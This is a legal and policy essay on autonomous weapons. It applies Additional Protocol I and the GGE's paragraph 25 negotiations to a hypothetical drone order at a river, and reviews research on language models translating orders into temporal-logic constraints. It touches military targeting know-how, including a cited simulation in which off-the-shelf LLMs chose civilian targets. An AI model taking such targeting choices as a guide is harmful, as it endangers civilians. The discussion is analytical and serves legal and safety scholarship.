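Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines an attack but doesn't fix where one ends and the next begins. The peace research institute SIPRI (2021) describes two ways to find the starting point. One is to look for the moment when a person or object comes into direct danger. At the river, that could be when a drone selects a tank to strike, or earlier, when it marks the tank as a possible target, or earlier still, when the drones start comparing camera images with the target profile, since from then on everything in the box is at risk. If the attack starts with that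 comparison, the two hours are a single attack, which ends when the drones stop searching, run out of munitions or receive an order to shut down. With either of the later starting points, a new attack can begin whenever new vehicles arrive.

The other way is to look for the human act that sets off the violence. The 1996 protocol on landmines applies the ban on indiscriminate use to placing a mine, and SIPRI thinks activating an autonomous weapon is probably the closest equivalent. Drones activated at a distant base might be an exception if they start searching only when they reach the river.

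The ICRC relies on the same comparison when it treats every engagement as starting at activation. It counts one attack for each object, even if several munitions hit it at once, so the operator would have begun seven attacks at the same moment without knowing there would be seven. This is an odd way to count, but the number matters less to the ICRC than the starting point, because it wants the operator to judge every possible strike beforehand.

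Sari cites two of the other answers legal scholars have proposed. Diego Mauri holds that a weapon system attacks when it releases force against a selected target. This also gives seven attacks, but the last begins 110 minutes after activation, when the operator may be out of contact. Jonathan Kwik argues that much of the disagreement over whether autonomous weapons are lawful comes from people using "attack" to mean different things. On the narrowest meaning, each firing is an attack, which Kwik thinks would essentially rule out autonomous systems. That meaning would also make little sense for older weapons, since a naval gun can fire dozens of rounds a second at one missile.

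The United States prefers a wide meaning of "attack". In a 2019 paper to the GGE, which SIPRI quotes, it said that a single firing might be only part of an attack, and that activating a weapon might not be an attack. On this reading, the river order could be one attack or four, depending on how closely the strikes are connected.

Counting by episode seems the easiest to defend, because one judgement can cover vehicles that arrive together in the same surroundings. But no treaty requires counting this way, and lawyers could disagree about whether tanks arriving 20 minutes apart belong to one episode.

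Whether a group of strikes counts as one attack or several matters most for proportionality, because commanders weigh the expected civilian harm against a larger military gain when the attack is defined more widely. Some states hold that commanders must assess the gain from the attack "as a whole", which favours the attacker more as the attack gets larger.

A broad definition of "attack" also makes it easier to change an operation without judging it again. Suppose the operator pauses the drones after an hour, adds trucks to the target profile and restarts the drones. SIPRI points out that a new attack presumably needs a new legal assessment, whereas resuming a suspended one may not. Adding trucks greatly increases the risk to civilians, so a definition that let the operator skip the assessment would be hard to accept.

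Article 51 of the Protocol forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. SIPRI asks whether this also stops an army from programming a weapon to strike several distinct targets on one mission without further guidance, and leaves the question open. The article probably doesn't rule out the river order, because the drones strike vehicles one at a time instead of bombarding the ground between them, and the box lies outside the village. But the rule shows that an attacker can't always treat several targets as one just because it planned the strikes together.

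### Checking each vehicle, whatever the count

Even if the whole operation counts as one attack, the operator would still have to verify its targets, because Article 57 requires people to verify "the objectives to be attacked" and a single attack can have many objectives. This wording supports Sari's view that the duty applies to each object the weapon will actually strike. For example, knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish that the thing in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry.

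The evidence for this reading is fairly strong. A 1958 ICRC draft referred to "the objective, or objectives" and required the attacker to identify them. Lawyers for Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, tried to justify attacks by the military character of the areas they hit. In 2009 the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected this argument and required the attacker to distinguish civilian from military targets case by case. Under Danish and Norwegian military manuals, putting an object on an approved target list doesn't complete the duty, because the intelligence must still be current when the attack takes place.

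The duty requires only what is feasible, so it doesn't necessarily require a person to look at every vehicle. Sari goes further and argues that a machine may do the checking. Article 57 gives the duty to people who plan or decide on an attack, but it doesn't limit the instruments they may use to fulfil it. If a person could feasibly check the target with more confidence than the system, then other things being equal the law requires the person to take part. If waiting for a person would remove most of the military benefit, the army may leave the whole check to the system, provided that the system is reliable enough and the benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

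This conflicts with the ICRC's view that people can't delegate legal determinations to machines. Sari thinks the ICRC must either insist that people complete every legal determination before activation or accept that a machine may carry out part of the duty. The first option would make all autonomous weapons unlawful, which the ICRC doesn't claim, because nobody can verify a vehicle that the drones haven't found yet. The ICRC could reply that matching an image to a profile is one of the technical tasks it already leaves to machines, and that the legal judgement is deciding whether the matching is good enough for this river on this day. That seems a reasonable answer when the task is distinguishing tanks from tractors.

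It is less convincing for proportionality. According to Sari, the rule can't be applied in full until somebody or something has chosen the actual target, because the expected harm depends on where that target is and what surrounds it. An army then has three options:

- have the drones send what they see to a person, who makes the assessment, at the cost of speed;
- have the software weigh civilian harm against military gain, which current systems can't do well enough;
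- program the drones to break off whenever civilians might be at risk, at the cost of many lawful targets.

A rule to hold fire near unarmoured vehicles and people on foot is an example of the last option. Sari notes that avoiding all risk to civilian property is harder, since buildings, roads or crops are usually nearby.

The value of the machine's check also depends on what the sensor measures. The Harpy drone breaks off its attack if the enemy radar goes silent, so it relies on the same signal that puts the target in the class. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, can compare camera images with features it has learned from examples of a target type, but those features are only a proxy for the legally relevant facts. The river drones have the same problem, because an armoured ambulance can be shaped much like a troop carrier.

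### The exclusion in paragraph 25

Paragraph 25 of the GGE's report defines lethal autonomous weapons as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Almost every such weapon carries out some human choice, so states had to decide which choices would exclude a weapon from the definition.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had no exclusion for systems whose targets a person had chosen. It provided only that a system could still be autonomous if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets. At the March 2026 session, some delegations warned that this could cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles already in use. The Chair then added an exclusion to the draft, which by June applied when "the personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack" determined the specific target or group of targets.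 In August the Chair proposed changing "group" to "specific group". A system still falls within the definition if people only set a range of potential targets or describe their characteristics.

The river order specifies characteristics, such as being armoured and inside the box. An army could still try to argue that "armoured vehicles between the two bridges" is a group that the operator has determined. Delegations spent much of the GGE's last session trying to prevent or preserve such arguments. The United Nations transcripts of those talks are machine-generated and unofficial, so anyone relying on exact words should check them against the final report.

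On 31 August, several delegations backed an ICRC proposal to refer to a "group of specific targets" instead. According to a United Nations transcript, Bangladesh feared that the Chair's phrase could let a system pick individual targets within a broader category. The ICRC wording would make clear that a person had determined each target in the group. South Korea thought that moving "specific" added nothing, and Spain wanted to keep the Chair's order.

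The change would have mattered more than South Korea acknowledged. If people must determine each target, three rocket launchers on a list count as chosen by a person even when they are far apart. A convoy might not count if nobody had singled out the vehicles in it.

Norway interpreted the Chair's phrase in almost the opposite way. According to a United Nations transcript from 1 September, it thought the exclusion covered one highly individualised target, such as an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate, or a group with a clear common identity because its members were together in space and time, such as a particular convoy of tanks on a particular road. But if an operator individually identified enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield, the system would still fall under the definition. Norway added that targets don't form a specific group merely because they are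 enemy combatants or enemy vehicles.

### Brazil's worry and Israel's reply

Brazil was concerned about the time between the choice of a target and the strike. Ireland shared the concern and explained that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer and farther a system operates. For example, an officer might identify one tank in a wood on Monday, and a drone might find it beside a clinic on Wednesday. The exclusion would apply because the officer has determined the specific target, even though he or she knows nothing about the clinic. Ireland called this a loophole and supported Brazil's proposal to take the circumstances of the strike into account.

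The Chair then suggested that people would also have to determine "the moment of engagement". Israel objected that this added a new condition to the exclusion. It argued that what matters is who determines the target, and that once people have determined it, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human".

Israel's reply is persuasive if the purpose of the definition is to separate weapons that choose their targets from those that don't. A homing missile that flies for longer than expected still isn't choosing its target. But Israel went too far in treating the choice of target as the critical judgement. Whether a strike on the tank beside the clinic is lawful depends mainly on who is in the clinic, and the officer made no judgement about that. Brazil identified a real danger, but the definition may be the wrong place to deal with it, since Article 57 applies to the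 strike in either case.

China pointed out that some weapons activated by their targets have existed since the First World War, and that their users can't know the moment of engagement, so requiring them to determine it would bring many non-autonomous weapons under the definition. The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances of engagement", which Norway, Canada and Denmark supported, and the United States suggested the timing of the attack. Singapore replied that nobody can determine circumstances such as sudden bad weather or the enemy's actions, and proposed that people take the anticipated circumstances into account.

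Belgium feared that such additions would exclude more autonomous weapons from the definition. That seems to be a mistake, because fewer weapons will be excluded if they have to meet two conditions instead of one.

### What the Chair put on record

On the evening of 4 September, before the group adopted the paragraph, the Chair stated in a formal session how the group had understood it. According to the United Nations transcript, a "specific group of targets" is one that the personnel themselves have determined, for example "a particular formation that the personnel identified". A category or class within which the system determines which objects to identify, select and engage is not such a group, and does not exclude the system from the definition.

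The Chair's statement describes the river order almost exactly, since the operator chose a class and the system chooses the vehicles. When the Chair invited delegations to comment, only Türkiye spoke, to say that it wouldn't discuss paragraph 25. A government that now calls "armoured vehicles between the two bridges" a specific group would have to explain why it accepted the statement without objection.

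The statement still doesn't mention the time or circumstances of the strike, so it doesn't answer Brazil. It also leaves "formation" ambiguous. The word can mean vehicles moving together, as in Norway's convoy, or a military unit. A battalion may spread its vehicles over many kilometres, and an order to destroy "the vehicles of the 3rd Battalion" would send drones to look for anything that resembled them. The operator would have identified a formation in one sense, but the system would choose its targets much as it does at the river. The Chair's contrast with a class suggests that the definition should cover such an order, but the word "formation" alone doesn't settle whether it does.

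The definition is also in some tension with its exclusion. The Chair said that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected tests based on its design purpose or primary function. Yet the exclusion depends on what people do before a particular attack. In the morning, software like Fury could hunt for any armoured vehicle, and in the afternoon it could strike one tank that an officer had picked out. Its capability would be the same both times, but the exclusion would apply only to the afternoon attack. The most sensible reading is that armies should design and test such a system as an autonomous weapon, and that the exclusion covers only the attacks in which people have chosen the target.

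### Five orders, from most to least specific

| Order | Example | What the system still chooses | Under the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named object | "Destroy the tank parked at the northern bridge" | Nothing, if it can't switch targets | No |
| Identified formation | "Destroy the six tanks driving down the east road" | Which tank to hit first | No, while they stay together |
| List of scattered objects | "Destroy these three rocket launchers", kilometres apart | Where to search, and in what order to strike | Disputed |
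| Class order | The river order | Which vehicles to strike | Yes |
| Effect-only order | "Keep the enemy on the far bank" | What type of thing to strike, and which ones | Yes |

**A named object.** Here a person has picked out one tank, and the drone only has to find it again. The ICRC likewise doesn't regard locking on to a predefined target as enough to make a weapon autonomous. The order can still become a class order if the software may substitute another target. Rafael, which makes the SPICE-250, leaves it to the user's policy whether the bomb may attack something else if it can't find its assigned target. If the tank has left the bridge and the drone may hit any other tank nearby, the drone selects which tank to attack, because the operator chose only the type of target.

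When the target is an identified formation, the operator has seen the six tanks or had a reliable report of them, and knows roughly where they are and what is around them. The drones may select which to hit first, but anything they strike should belong to the group the operator had in mind. But if the tanks scatter, the drones have to search woods and farmyards for single vehicles and may find tanks that were never in the column. On Norway's reading, the tanks are then no longer close enough in space and time to count as a specific group.

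A list of scattered objects is the hardest case. Norway would place it under the definition, while Israel's emphasis on who determines the target suggests it falls outside. The Chair's statement fits either view, because people have determined the grouping but a list isn't much like a formation.

On Norway's view, if an officer sent three separate orders, each naming one launcher, all three attacks would be outside the definition. Combining the orders in one message would bring the attacks under it, even though the officer knew just as much about each launcher. The better test is probably whether the drones have to search. If each drone is assigned a launcher at a known position, the combined message is just three orders for named objects. But if the launchers have moved and the drones must pick them out from many vehicles, Norway has good reason to treat the system as choosing its targets.

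**A class order.** The operator at the river has usefully limited the choice, but limits on time, area or munitions, however many, don't amount to choosing the vehicle. Even if only one tank turns up in two hours, the operator didn't choose that tank, because the drones would have struck a different one had it arrived first.

Under an effect-only order, the operator hasn't chosen the class of target, so the exclusion can't apply. Sari notes that most writers assume autonomous weapons don't define their own sets of targets, but under this kind of order they would. Sari also thinks it unrealistic for now to expect a deployed weapon to complete the whole process of target selection, because it would need the computing power and intelligence feeds of a headquarters. Planning software at a headquarters could have both. A more modest system might choose among target types that officers had approved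 in advance. People would then have set the limits but not decided what to attack.

### Coming under the definition

The agreed text does not forbid everything it covers, though *The Express Tribune*'s "UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons" (2026) describes it as defining what critics call "killer robots", which might suggest that it does. If an order comes under paragraph 25, the report's requirement of control and human judgement applies, along with measures such as limits on target types, time and area. Sari observes of the June draft that banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest would make no sense if all of them were unlawful. The river order falls under the definition and may still be lawful, for instance if the village is empty.

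An order outside the definition can also be unlawful. If a person names the tank beside the bus, the paragraph doesn't apply, but the proportionality rule does. New Zealand did not want the exclusion to imply that such uses were exempt from other relevant safeguards.

Individual strikes at the river would also fall outside the definition if the drones reported the column on the road and waited for an operator to check its surroundings and order an attack on those four tanks. This would need a working link and some time, but it would give the operator a chance to notice the bus.

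Merely tapping "approve" might also formally take a system outside the definition. The definition covers systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so an army could argue that a person who approves every suggestion has done the selecting. Some states objected to joining the three functions with "and" for this reason, and Sari considers the concern valid. Sari proposes defining selection broadly enough to include the search and the matching as well as the final approval, so that the operator's tap would no longer be enough to exclude the system.

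## Whether an order in words fixes what will be struck

A language model turns the operator's two sentences into instructions for the drones at the river, and all three positions on human judgement assume that these instructions preserve the operator's limits. Asaro and Sharkey rely on this assumption least, since a person who studies each target has a second chance to notice that the software misread the order.

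### From a sentence to a rule

Engineers often turn instructions for robots into temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. One variety, signal temporal logic, can handle measurements such as distance. In this notation, G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment", with the period in brackets. Most of the river order's limits then fit on one line, with time in minutes and distance in metres:

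> G[0,120] (strike → armoured ∧ inside box ∧ distance from village ≥ 300)

The arrow means that a strike requires everything to its right, and ∧ means "and". At every moment for two hours, the drones may strike something only if it is armoured, inside the box and at least 300 metres from the village. A separate count would limit the munitions to eight. Ordinary software can then check each proposed strike against the rule without a language model.

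The line governs strikes during the two hours but no longer restricts a strike in the 121st minute, so the order needs a second rule that forbids strikes after the two hours. An operator could easily miss the lost limit because the line still contains the number 120.

A one-letter error can do more damage. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) gives the example of a projector blind that "must remain closed for the next 5 minutes". A small language model translated this with F instead of G, so the formula required the blind to be closed only at some point in the five minutes. The same error in the river order would let the drones ignore the limits for nearly all of the two hours.

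Software that plans from such a rule can guarantee that its plan obeys the rule. But *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that this guarantee is relative to the translated rule, the way the software ties the rule's words to real objects, and the software's model of what the robot's actions do. If the rule is mistranslated, even a perfect planner will carry out the mistranslated version.

### What the river order leaves open

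Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, distinguish vague instructions from ambiguous ones. The river order is vague because it leaves out a detail, and ambiguous because it has two or more plausible readings.

"Crossing" is vague because it might begin when a vehicle enters the water, reaches the bank, or turns off the main road towards the river. The earlier the model sets this point, the more vehicles the drones may strike, including some that were never going to cross. "Armoured" is vague too, since it could mean tanks alone or anything with armour plate.

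The order "Keep 300 metres from the village" could limit where the drones fly or where they strike. If the operator means it as a safety margin for the villagers but the model applies it only to flight, a drone 310 metres from the village could release a munition at a vehicle only 200 metres from the village.

The order also does not specify that the vehicles must belong to the enemy. A lieutenant would assume this, but the software will spare friendly tanks only if someone has built that limit in elsewhere. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of research on robots that handle objects, makes the general point that if the translation into a written specification misses an implicit limit, a planner can satisfy the specification and still violate what the user meant by safety.

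Goals and limits can also conflict. Suppose a tank heads for the water 280 metres from the village. Striking it would serve the goal but break the margin. The operator surely meant the margin to take priority, but whether it does depends on how the software stores it. If the margin is a hard rule, the drones hold fire. If the software instead weighs a penalty for breaking the margin against the benefit of stopping the tank, the drones will strike a valuable enough tank.

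*STeP* (2026) compared similar designs on robot-arm tasks with added restrictions. A learned control system and a planner that treated the restrictions as penalties both often broke them, and a robot could do so and still complete its basic task. The paper's own system, which kept the restrictions as explicit rules throughout the task, did much better. For a weapon, this is a strong argument for hard rules, even though they will sometimes let a tank escape.

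An order that states only an effect leaves the most unspecified, because the model has to choose the type of target. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts in which three off-the-shelf language models chose military actions. All three chose some civilian objects as targets. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. These are old models in a strategic game, so the numbers are a poor guide to what drone software would do now. The difference between the models is more informative, because it means an army could change what gets struck by changing its software supplier, even if commanders gave the same orders.

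### What experiments have found

Some of the best evidence on translating whole missions comes from spacecraft. In *OrbitTAMP*, Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues (2026) tested commands for one spacecraft to approach and inspect another, including manoeuvres, timings, limits and priorities. They wrote 300 structured missions first and generated the commands from them, so they knew the correct translation of every command.

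OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra recovered the entire structured order from 98 per cent of the commands in each of three sets of 100. Two models small enough for limited hardware did so for 70 to 78 per cent. This difference matters for armed drones that must work without cloud access.

One of the three sets of commands used a clipped radio style that the researchers had not used when developing their instructions to the models. GPT-5.6 Terra still scored 98 per cent on this set. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the small models, scored 70 per cent, compared with 78 per cent on new commands in the familiar style. A conventional program with hand-written language rules fell from 92 per cent to 57 per cent.

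A wrong translation can still produce a mission that runs smoothly. With the hand-written rules, 85 per cent of the radio-style commands led to a workable flight, but only 60 per cent led to one that matched the command. Automatic checks helped Qwen3.5-9B correct some of its mistakes, raising its score on one set from 75 to 88 per cent. Most of the remaining errors were validly formatted commands with the wrong meaning. A program that checks the river order's format would also accept "all tracked vehicles" in place of "tanks".

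*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested limits more directly by adding a one-sentence restriction to each problem in two standard planning puzzles, stacking blocks and finding a coin in a house. One restriction was that no stack could ever be more than one block high. The restrictions often halved the share of correct plans, and even the strongest model, Gemini-3-Flash, did about 30 per cent worse.

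That decline overstates how often models drop a limit, because a restricted puzzle is also harder to solve. But missing or wrongly encoded restrictions were among the most common errors of meaning when the models wrote formal descriptions of the problem. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles are very simple.

Even when an order is translated correctly, a language model that keeps making decisions during the mission can get them wrong. Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, had six models run a simulated group of ten drones. In one task, the drones collected readings from sensors in a field, and the model had to start irrigation if average humidity was low or the temperature was high. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected all the readings in nine runs out of ten but made the right decision in only four. GPT-5.2 tended to irrigate when it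 shouldn't have, and DeepSeek tended to do the opposite. GLM 4.7 decided correctly every time.

In another task, GPT-5.2 succeeded in only two of ten runs. It often got the drones to their assigned positions but failed to land and disarm them all, which was the condition for ending the mission. Ten runs per model is a small sample, and newer models may well do better. Still, the irrigation rule is simpler than the conditions for a strike at the river, and ordinary code can compare two numbers without error. A designer should therefore let the language model draft the conditions and have ordinary code apply them.

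Each model's ten runs began from identical conditions, so the differences between runs came from the model alone. The ICRC warns that "non-deterministic AI", which can respond differently to the same input, greatly increases the unpredictability of autonomous weapons. An operator who tested the river order on Monday could not be sure that the same words would produce the same task on Tuesday. Reportedly, the GGE's final report no longer refers to predictability.

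### Speech and rewording

Spoken orders add another source of error. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, tested a system with 13 actions, none of them a strike. They used synthetic speech in 11 accents, and the system identified both the action and the drone or team addressed in 70.5 per cent of clean recordings and 62.9 per cent of noisy ones. The researchers deliberately corrupted some commands, and some of the synthetic speech was hard even for people to understand, so the system might do better with a trained officer and a good microphone.

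Their system also had trouble distinguishing "abort", which ends the mission, from "suspend", which makes a drone hover and wait. Phrases such as "stop what you are doing" could trigger either command. The river order depends on the word "stop", and an operator who sees the bus and shouts "stop" at the drones needs the software to interpret it correctly at once.

Older kinds of robot software are also sensitive to wording. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. On reworded instructions they had not been trained on, the models' success rates ranged from 51 to 82 per cent, a much wider spread than on the original wording. Robots that use recent frontier models as planners are far less sensitive to wording. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), the success rate of each of seven such systems varied by only 0.9 to 4.5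 percentage points between standard, vague and specific versions of the same tasks.

A system can be steady without being accurate. The one built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 varied by about one point, but it succeeded at only 35 per cent of the tasks under the standard wording. It is also a concern when a robot does almost as well with vague instructions as with specific ones, since it presumably looks at the scene and guesses which object the person meant. That is helpful on a kitchen table, but at the river the operator would not see that the order had left a choice open if the system guessed well.

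None of these success rates transfers directly to armed drones. An army could teach operators set phrases, test the software on its own vocabulary and use stronger models than most of these. But its operators would be tired and under fire, jamming could force the drones to rely on a small onboard model, and the enemy would try to mislead them. The same kinds of mistake would probably occur, because weapon software must also turn sentences into fields and rules. They would be harder to detect, because the spacecraft researchers wrote the structured mission before the sentence and could check the output against it, while an army would have no such record of what an operator meant by "armoured".

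### Five limits at 99 per cent

The river order has five limits: the time, the box, the distance from the village, the target type and the number of munitions. Suppose the software renders each limit correctly 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95.1 per cent. About 4.9 per cent of orders, or roughly ten in 200, would contain at least one error.

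| Assumption | Orders with at least one error | In 200 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Five limits at 99%, errors always occur together | 1% | 2 |
| Five limits at 99%, errors independent | 4.9% | About 10 |
| Five limits at 99%, errors never occur together | 5% | 10 |
| Five limits at 98%, errors independent | 9.6% | About 19 |
| Ten limits at 99%, errors independent | 9.6% | About 19 |

Errors are independent if an error in the box makes an error in the village margin neither more nor less likely. That is doubtful here, because one misheard sentence or misaligned map could cause both errors. The spacecraft results also suggest that errors cluster. On the radio-style commands, GPT-5.6 Terra got 98 per cent of individual fields right and also 98 per cent of whole orders. If errors were independent, an order with five such fields would have been entirely right only about 90 per cent of the time.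 Two faulty orders are little evidence, but if errors cluster at the river too, fewer than ten orders in 200 would be faulty, and each faulty order would tend to contain more errors.

Errors can also repeat from one order to the next. A model that classes ambulances as "armoured vehicles" may do so in all 200 orders. Its average accuracy over many phrases could still be 99 per cent, even though every operator who used this phrase would get the wrong target type. Testers therefore need to check the most important phrases individually.

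The errors also differ in their consequences, although the calculation counts each as one error. The army loses a shot if the software records seven munitions instead of eight, whereas an ambulance crew may die if it widens the target type.

Even 99 per cent per limit may be too high an estimate. Ye and Yin tested seven language models on 500 requirements written by experts, and the strong models translated only about 89 per cent of them correctly at the first attempt. A newer generation of models did no better. Ye and Yin argue that the errors come partly from the requirements, because a sentence may omit something its author had in mind, which no translator can recover.

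### Translating and targeting

OpenAI's role in the Pentagon's contest is reportedly limited to translating commands. Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that this excludes operating the swarm, integrating weapons and "targeting authority". Their account is second-hand and omits what the translated instructions contain, which is the most important detail here.

The claim is plausible if authority means the power to order a strike. A clerk who copies out a grid reference for an artillery battery has no such authority, but can still determine what is struck, because the shells will land in the wrong place if the clerk writes down the wrong number.

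How much the translator determines depends on the order. If the order names a single tank, the model only has to pass that choice on, and a mistake would be like the clerk's.

Translating "armoured vehicles" includes choosing a target profile, and some component has to make that choice. If OpenAI's model only passes the two words on, the company's distinction between translating and targeting holds, but the same question arises for whichever program converts the words into a profile. If the model selects between a profile for tanks and one for all tracked vehicles, it determines which vehicles the drones may destroy, and nobody reviews that selection before the strike at the river. In that case, translating the order is also targeting, whatever the contract calls the software's role.

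An effect-only order goes further still, since a model that proposes what to destroy is doing a substantial part of a targeting staff's work.

OpenAI or its partners could defend the line by limiting what the model may write. Ameri and colleagues restricted their model to a closed list of actions and addressees, and had it answer "unknown" when the intended action was unclear. A model that translates orders for a weapon could likewise be restricted to target profiles that officers and lawyers had approved. The model could still change what the drones strike by picking the wrong profile, so the operator would also have to see and confirm the choice.

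### A fixed order that the operator checks

Supporters of goal-level tasking can answer most of these problems by no longer treating the sentence as the order. The language model would write only a draft, and the drones would obey a structured version that the operator had checked. This could work as follows:

1. The model fills in a fixed form, taking target types only from the approved list.
2. It leaves blank whatever the sentence doesn't settle, and asks the operator.
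3. Separate software describes the completed form in plain words and draws the box and the village margin on the map.
4. The operator corrects the form or accepts it.
5. After that, nothing except a new human decision can change the form, and conventional software tests every strike against it.

There is good evidence for most of these steps. The spacecraft system leaves unstated fields blank, and its later planning stages can't overwrite anything the operator specified. The system built by Fang and colleagues detected vague and ambiguous requirements with an average accuracy of 90.9 per cent and asked users about them. Human evaluators found that it clarified 93.8 per cent of the defective ones. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a translator that asks for help only when it is unsure. With a target of 99 per cent accuracy, it needed help in only 4 per cent of scenarios. But the test instructions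 were similar to those used to calibrate the system, and orders in a new war may be less familiar.

Reading the finished translation back to the operator matters more than asking questions beforehand, because a model can mistranslate even a clear sentence. The worked example in *ClarifySTL* seems to contain such a mistake. The user explains that a 30-second period starts when a signal first passes a threshold, but under the usual rules of the notation, the printed formula starts it at time zero.

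Ye and Yin had their software turn each formula back into ordinary language, so that a user could compare it with what they meant and ask for changes. This raised the strong models' accuracy from about 89 per cent to between 98.0 and 99.2 per cent. Describing a formula in words is much easier than writing one, and the descriptions agreed with expert judgements in 99.5 per cent of cases. When Ye and Yin replaced the specific corrections with a bare instruction to try again, most of the improvement disappeared.

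With a check like this, the river order's five limits would very probably be the ones the operator intended. The operator would learn before launch whether the 300 metres applied to the drones or to their targets, and whether "armoured" included troop carriers. The check restores much of the link between the operator's judgement and the machine's instructions, and removes the best reason to think plain-language orders are inherently worse than a menu.

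A fixed order also takes away some of the speed and flexibility that make these systems attractive. Breaking Defense describes the challenge for the Pentagon's software as adapting a plan to new information without stopping to ask for new instructions. Drones that had lost the link could still swap tasks among themselves, but they would have to break off if the order no longer fitted the situation.

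However, a correctly formed order may still fail to ensure the intended result. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether sets of formal rules would ensure that a robot team won a game of capture the flag. The participants were right only 45 per cent of the time. They tended to approve rules that could lead to defeat, and they were nearly as confident when wrong as when right. Writing the rules out in English made no detectable difference.

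These results fit with Ye and Yin's because Ye and Yin's users only checked whether a description matched what they had meant, whereas Siu and colleagues asked people to work out whether the rules excluded every bad outcome. The ICRC's test requires the operator to do something close to working out whether the rules exclude every bad outcome. An operator could confirm every field of the river order and still overlook the friendly tank, or the bus beside the enemy tank, because neither appears on the form.

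Designers could make that harder to overlook by showing the operator examples of strikes the form would permit, including worrying ones. An operator who saw no problem with the words "armoured vehicles" would probably correct the order after seeing a picture of an armoured ambulance at the edge of the box, marked as a permitted target. However, someone would first have to think of the ambulance to include it.

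## How far ahead a strike can be judged

Even if the software carries out the river order exactly as the operator meant it, a drone may strike almost two hours after the operator makes the legal judgement at activation. By then, some of the facts behind that judgement may have changed.

SIPRI splits the problem into three questions: how far ahead people may assess an attack, when they may assume that the assessment still holds, and whether they must assess again after activation. In 2021 it found that states had yet to take detailed positions on any of them. Most seemed to think that the assessment has to come closer to the strike when the surroundings change faster or civilians are more likely to be there. The GGE's Chair noted in 2020 that human judgement needed to be "reasonably temporally proximate to an attack". That phrase sets no time limit, and no single limit would work, because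 the facts behind the three rules on attacks go out of date at very different speeds.

### Distinction: tanks, buses and people

A tank seen an hour ago is almost certainly still a military objective. A bus that carried troops an hour ago probably isn't one if the soldiers have got off. Somebody watching the bus could judge its status, but the judgement would hold only while the soldiers stayed on board.

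The tank's status is more stable, but it can also change. A tank that the drones burnt out forty minutes earlier may still match the target profile, but it is no longer a military objective, because hitting it again would achieve nothing. The operator's own side might also have captured a tank and be using it. An operator can judge strikes on tanks two hours ahead with fair confidence only if the drones can tell a working tank from a wreck, and an enemy tank from a friendly one.

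A person's legal status can change within seconds. The law forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they have surrendered or because wounds or sickness have left them defenceless. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical care. When a weapon is activated, nobody can judge who will be *hors de combat* by the time it strikes, partly because the operation itself may cause the wounds.

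Suppose the first munition at the river breaks a tank's tracks and the crew climb out, two of them wounded and one waving a cloth. The tank is still armoured, inside the box and far enough from the village, so the order allows a second strike on it. That strike could kill people whom the law now protects from attack. The operator could reduce the danger by allowing one munition per vehicle and requiring a person to look before any second strike.

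The ICRC also warns about armies using autonomous weapons against people in large numbers. If the weapons can't detect that someone has surrendered or been wounded, they may keep striking until nobody is left alive. Depending on the circumstances, this could break the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The warning doesn't apply directly to the river order, whose targets are vehicles.

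### Proportionality: each strike changes the next

The ICRC notes that destroying two identical objects can bring different military gains, depending on how the wider battle has developed when each is hit. At the river, the drones' own earlier strikes can change the gain from later ones.

Suppose four tanks come to the bank to cover an infantry crossing. The drones destroy two, the infantry give up, and the other two tanks turn back. Those two are still military objectives, and destroying them would weaken the enemy but no longer prevent a crossing. If every strike endangers the same farmhouse, the risk that was acceptable for the first tank may be excessive for the fourth.

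The value of a target can also rise. If the enemy has two vehicles that can clear mines from the far bank and the drones destroy one, the other becomes the enemy's only means of opening a route. An operator therefore can't assume that each strike is worth a little less than the one before.

Earlier strikes can change the expected harm too. The ICRC counts indirect harm to civilians, however distant in time or place, if the attacker could reasonably foresee it. If a wreck from the first strike blocks the southern bridge, a second wreck on the northern bridge might cut the village off from its hospital. The second strike would then do much more harm than the first, even though the two could look identical on the operator's map.

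Weighing the whole operation at once would average out these differences, but the ICRC says that even an attack considered as a whole must be "a finite event with defined limits". For vehicles that arrive separately, an operator could judge the strikes in advance by assuming the lowest value that any of them might plausibly have, such as that of hitting a retreating tank, and allowing only the harm that value would justify. But the drones would then hold fire in some cases where a person on the spot could lawfully attack, perhaps at the decisive moment of the battle.

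### Precautions: stopping when the facts change

Article 57 requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. If an approaching tank turns out to be friendly, the operator must cancel the strike. If a bus is passing an enemy tank, suspending the strike for a minute may be enough.

Under the ICRC's reading, people must do everything feasible to call off an unlawful attack, and must collect information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Otherwise, the words "becomes apparent" would seem to let an army reduce its duties by watching less, because an operator who isn't looking won't notice that an attack is unlawful.

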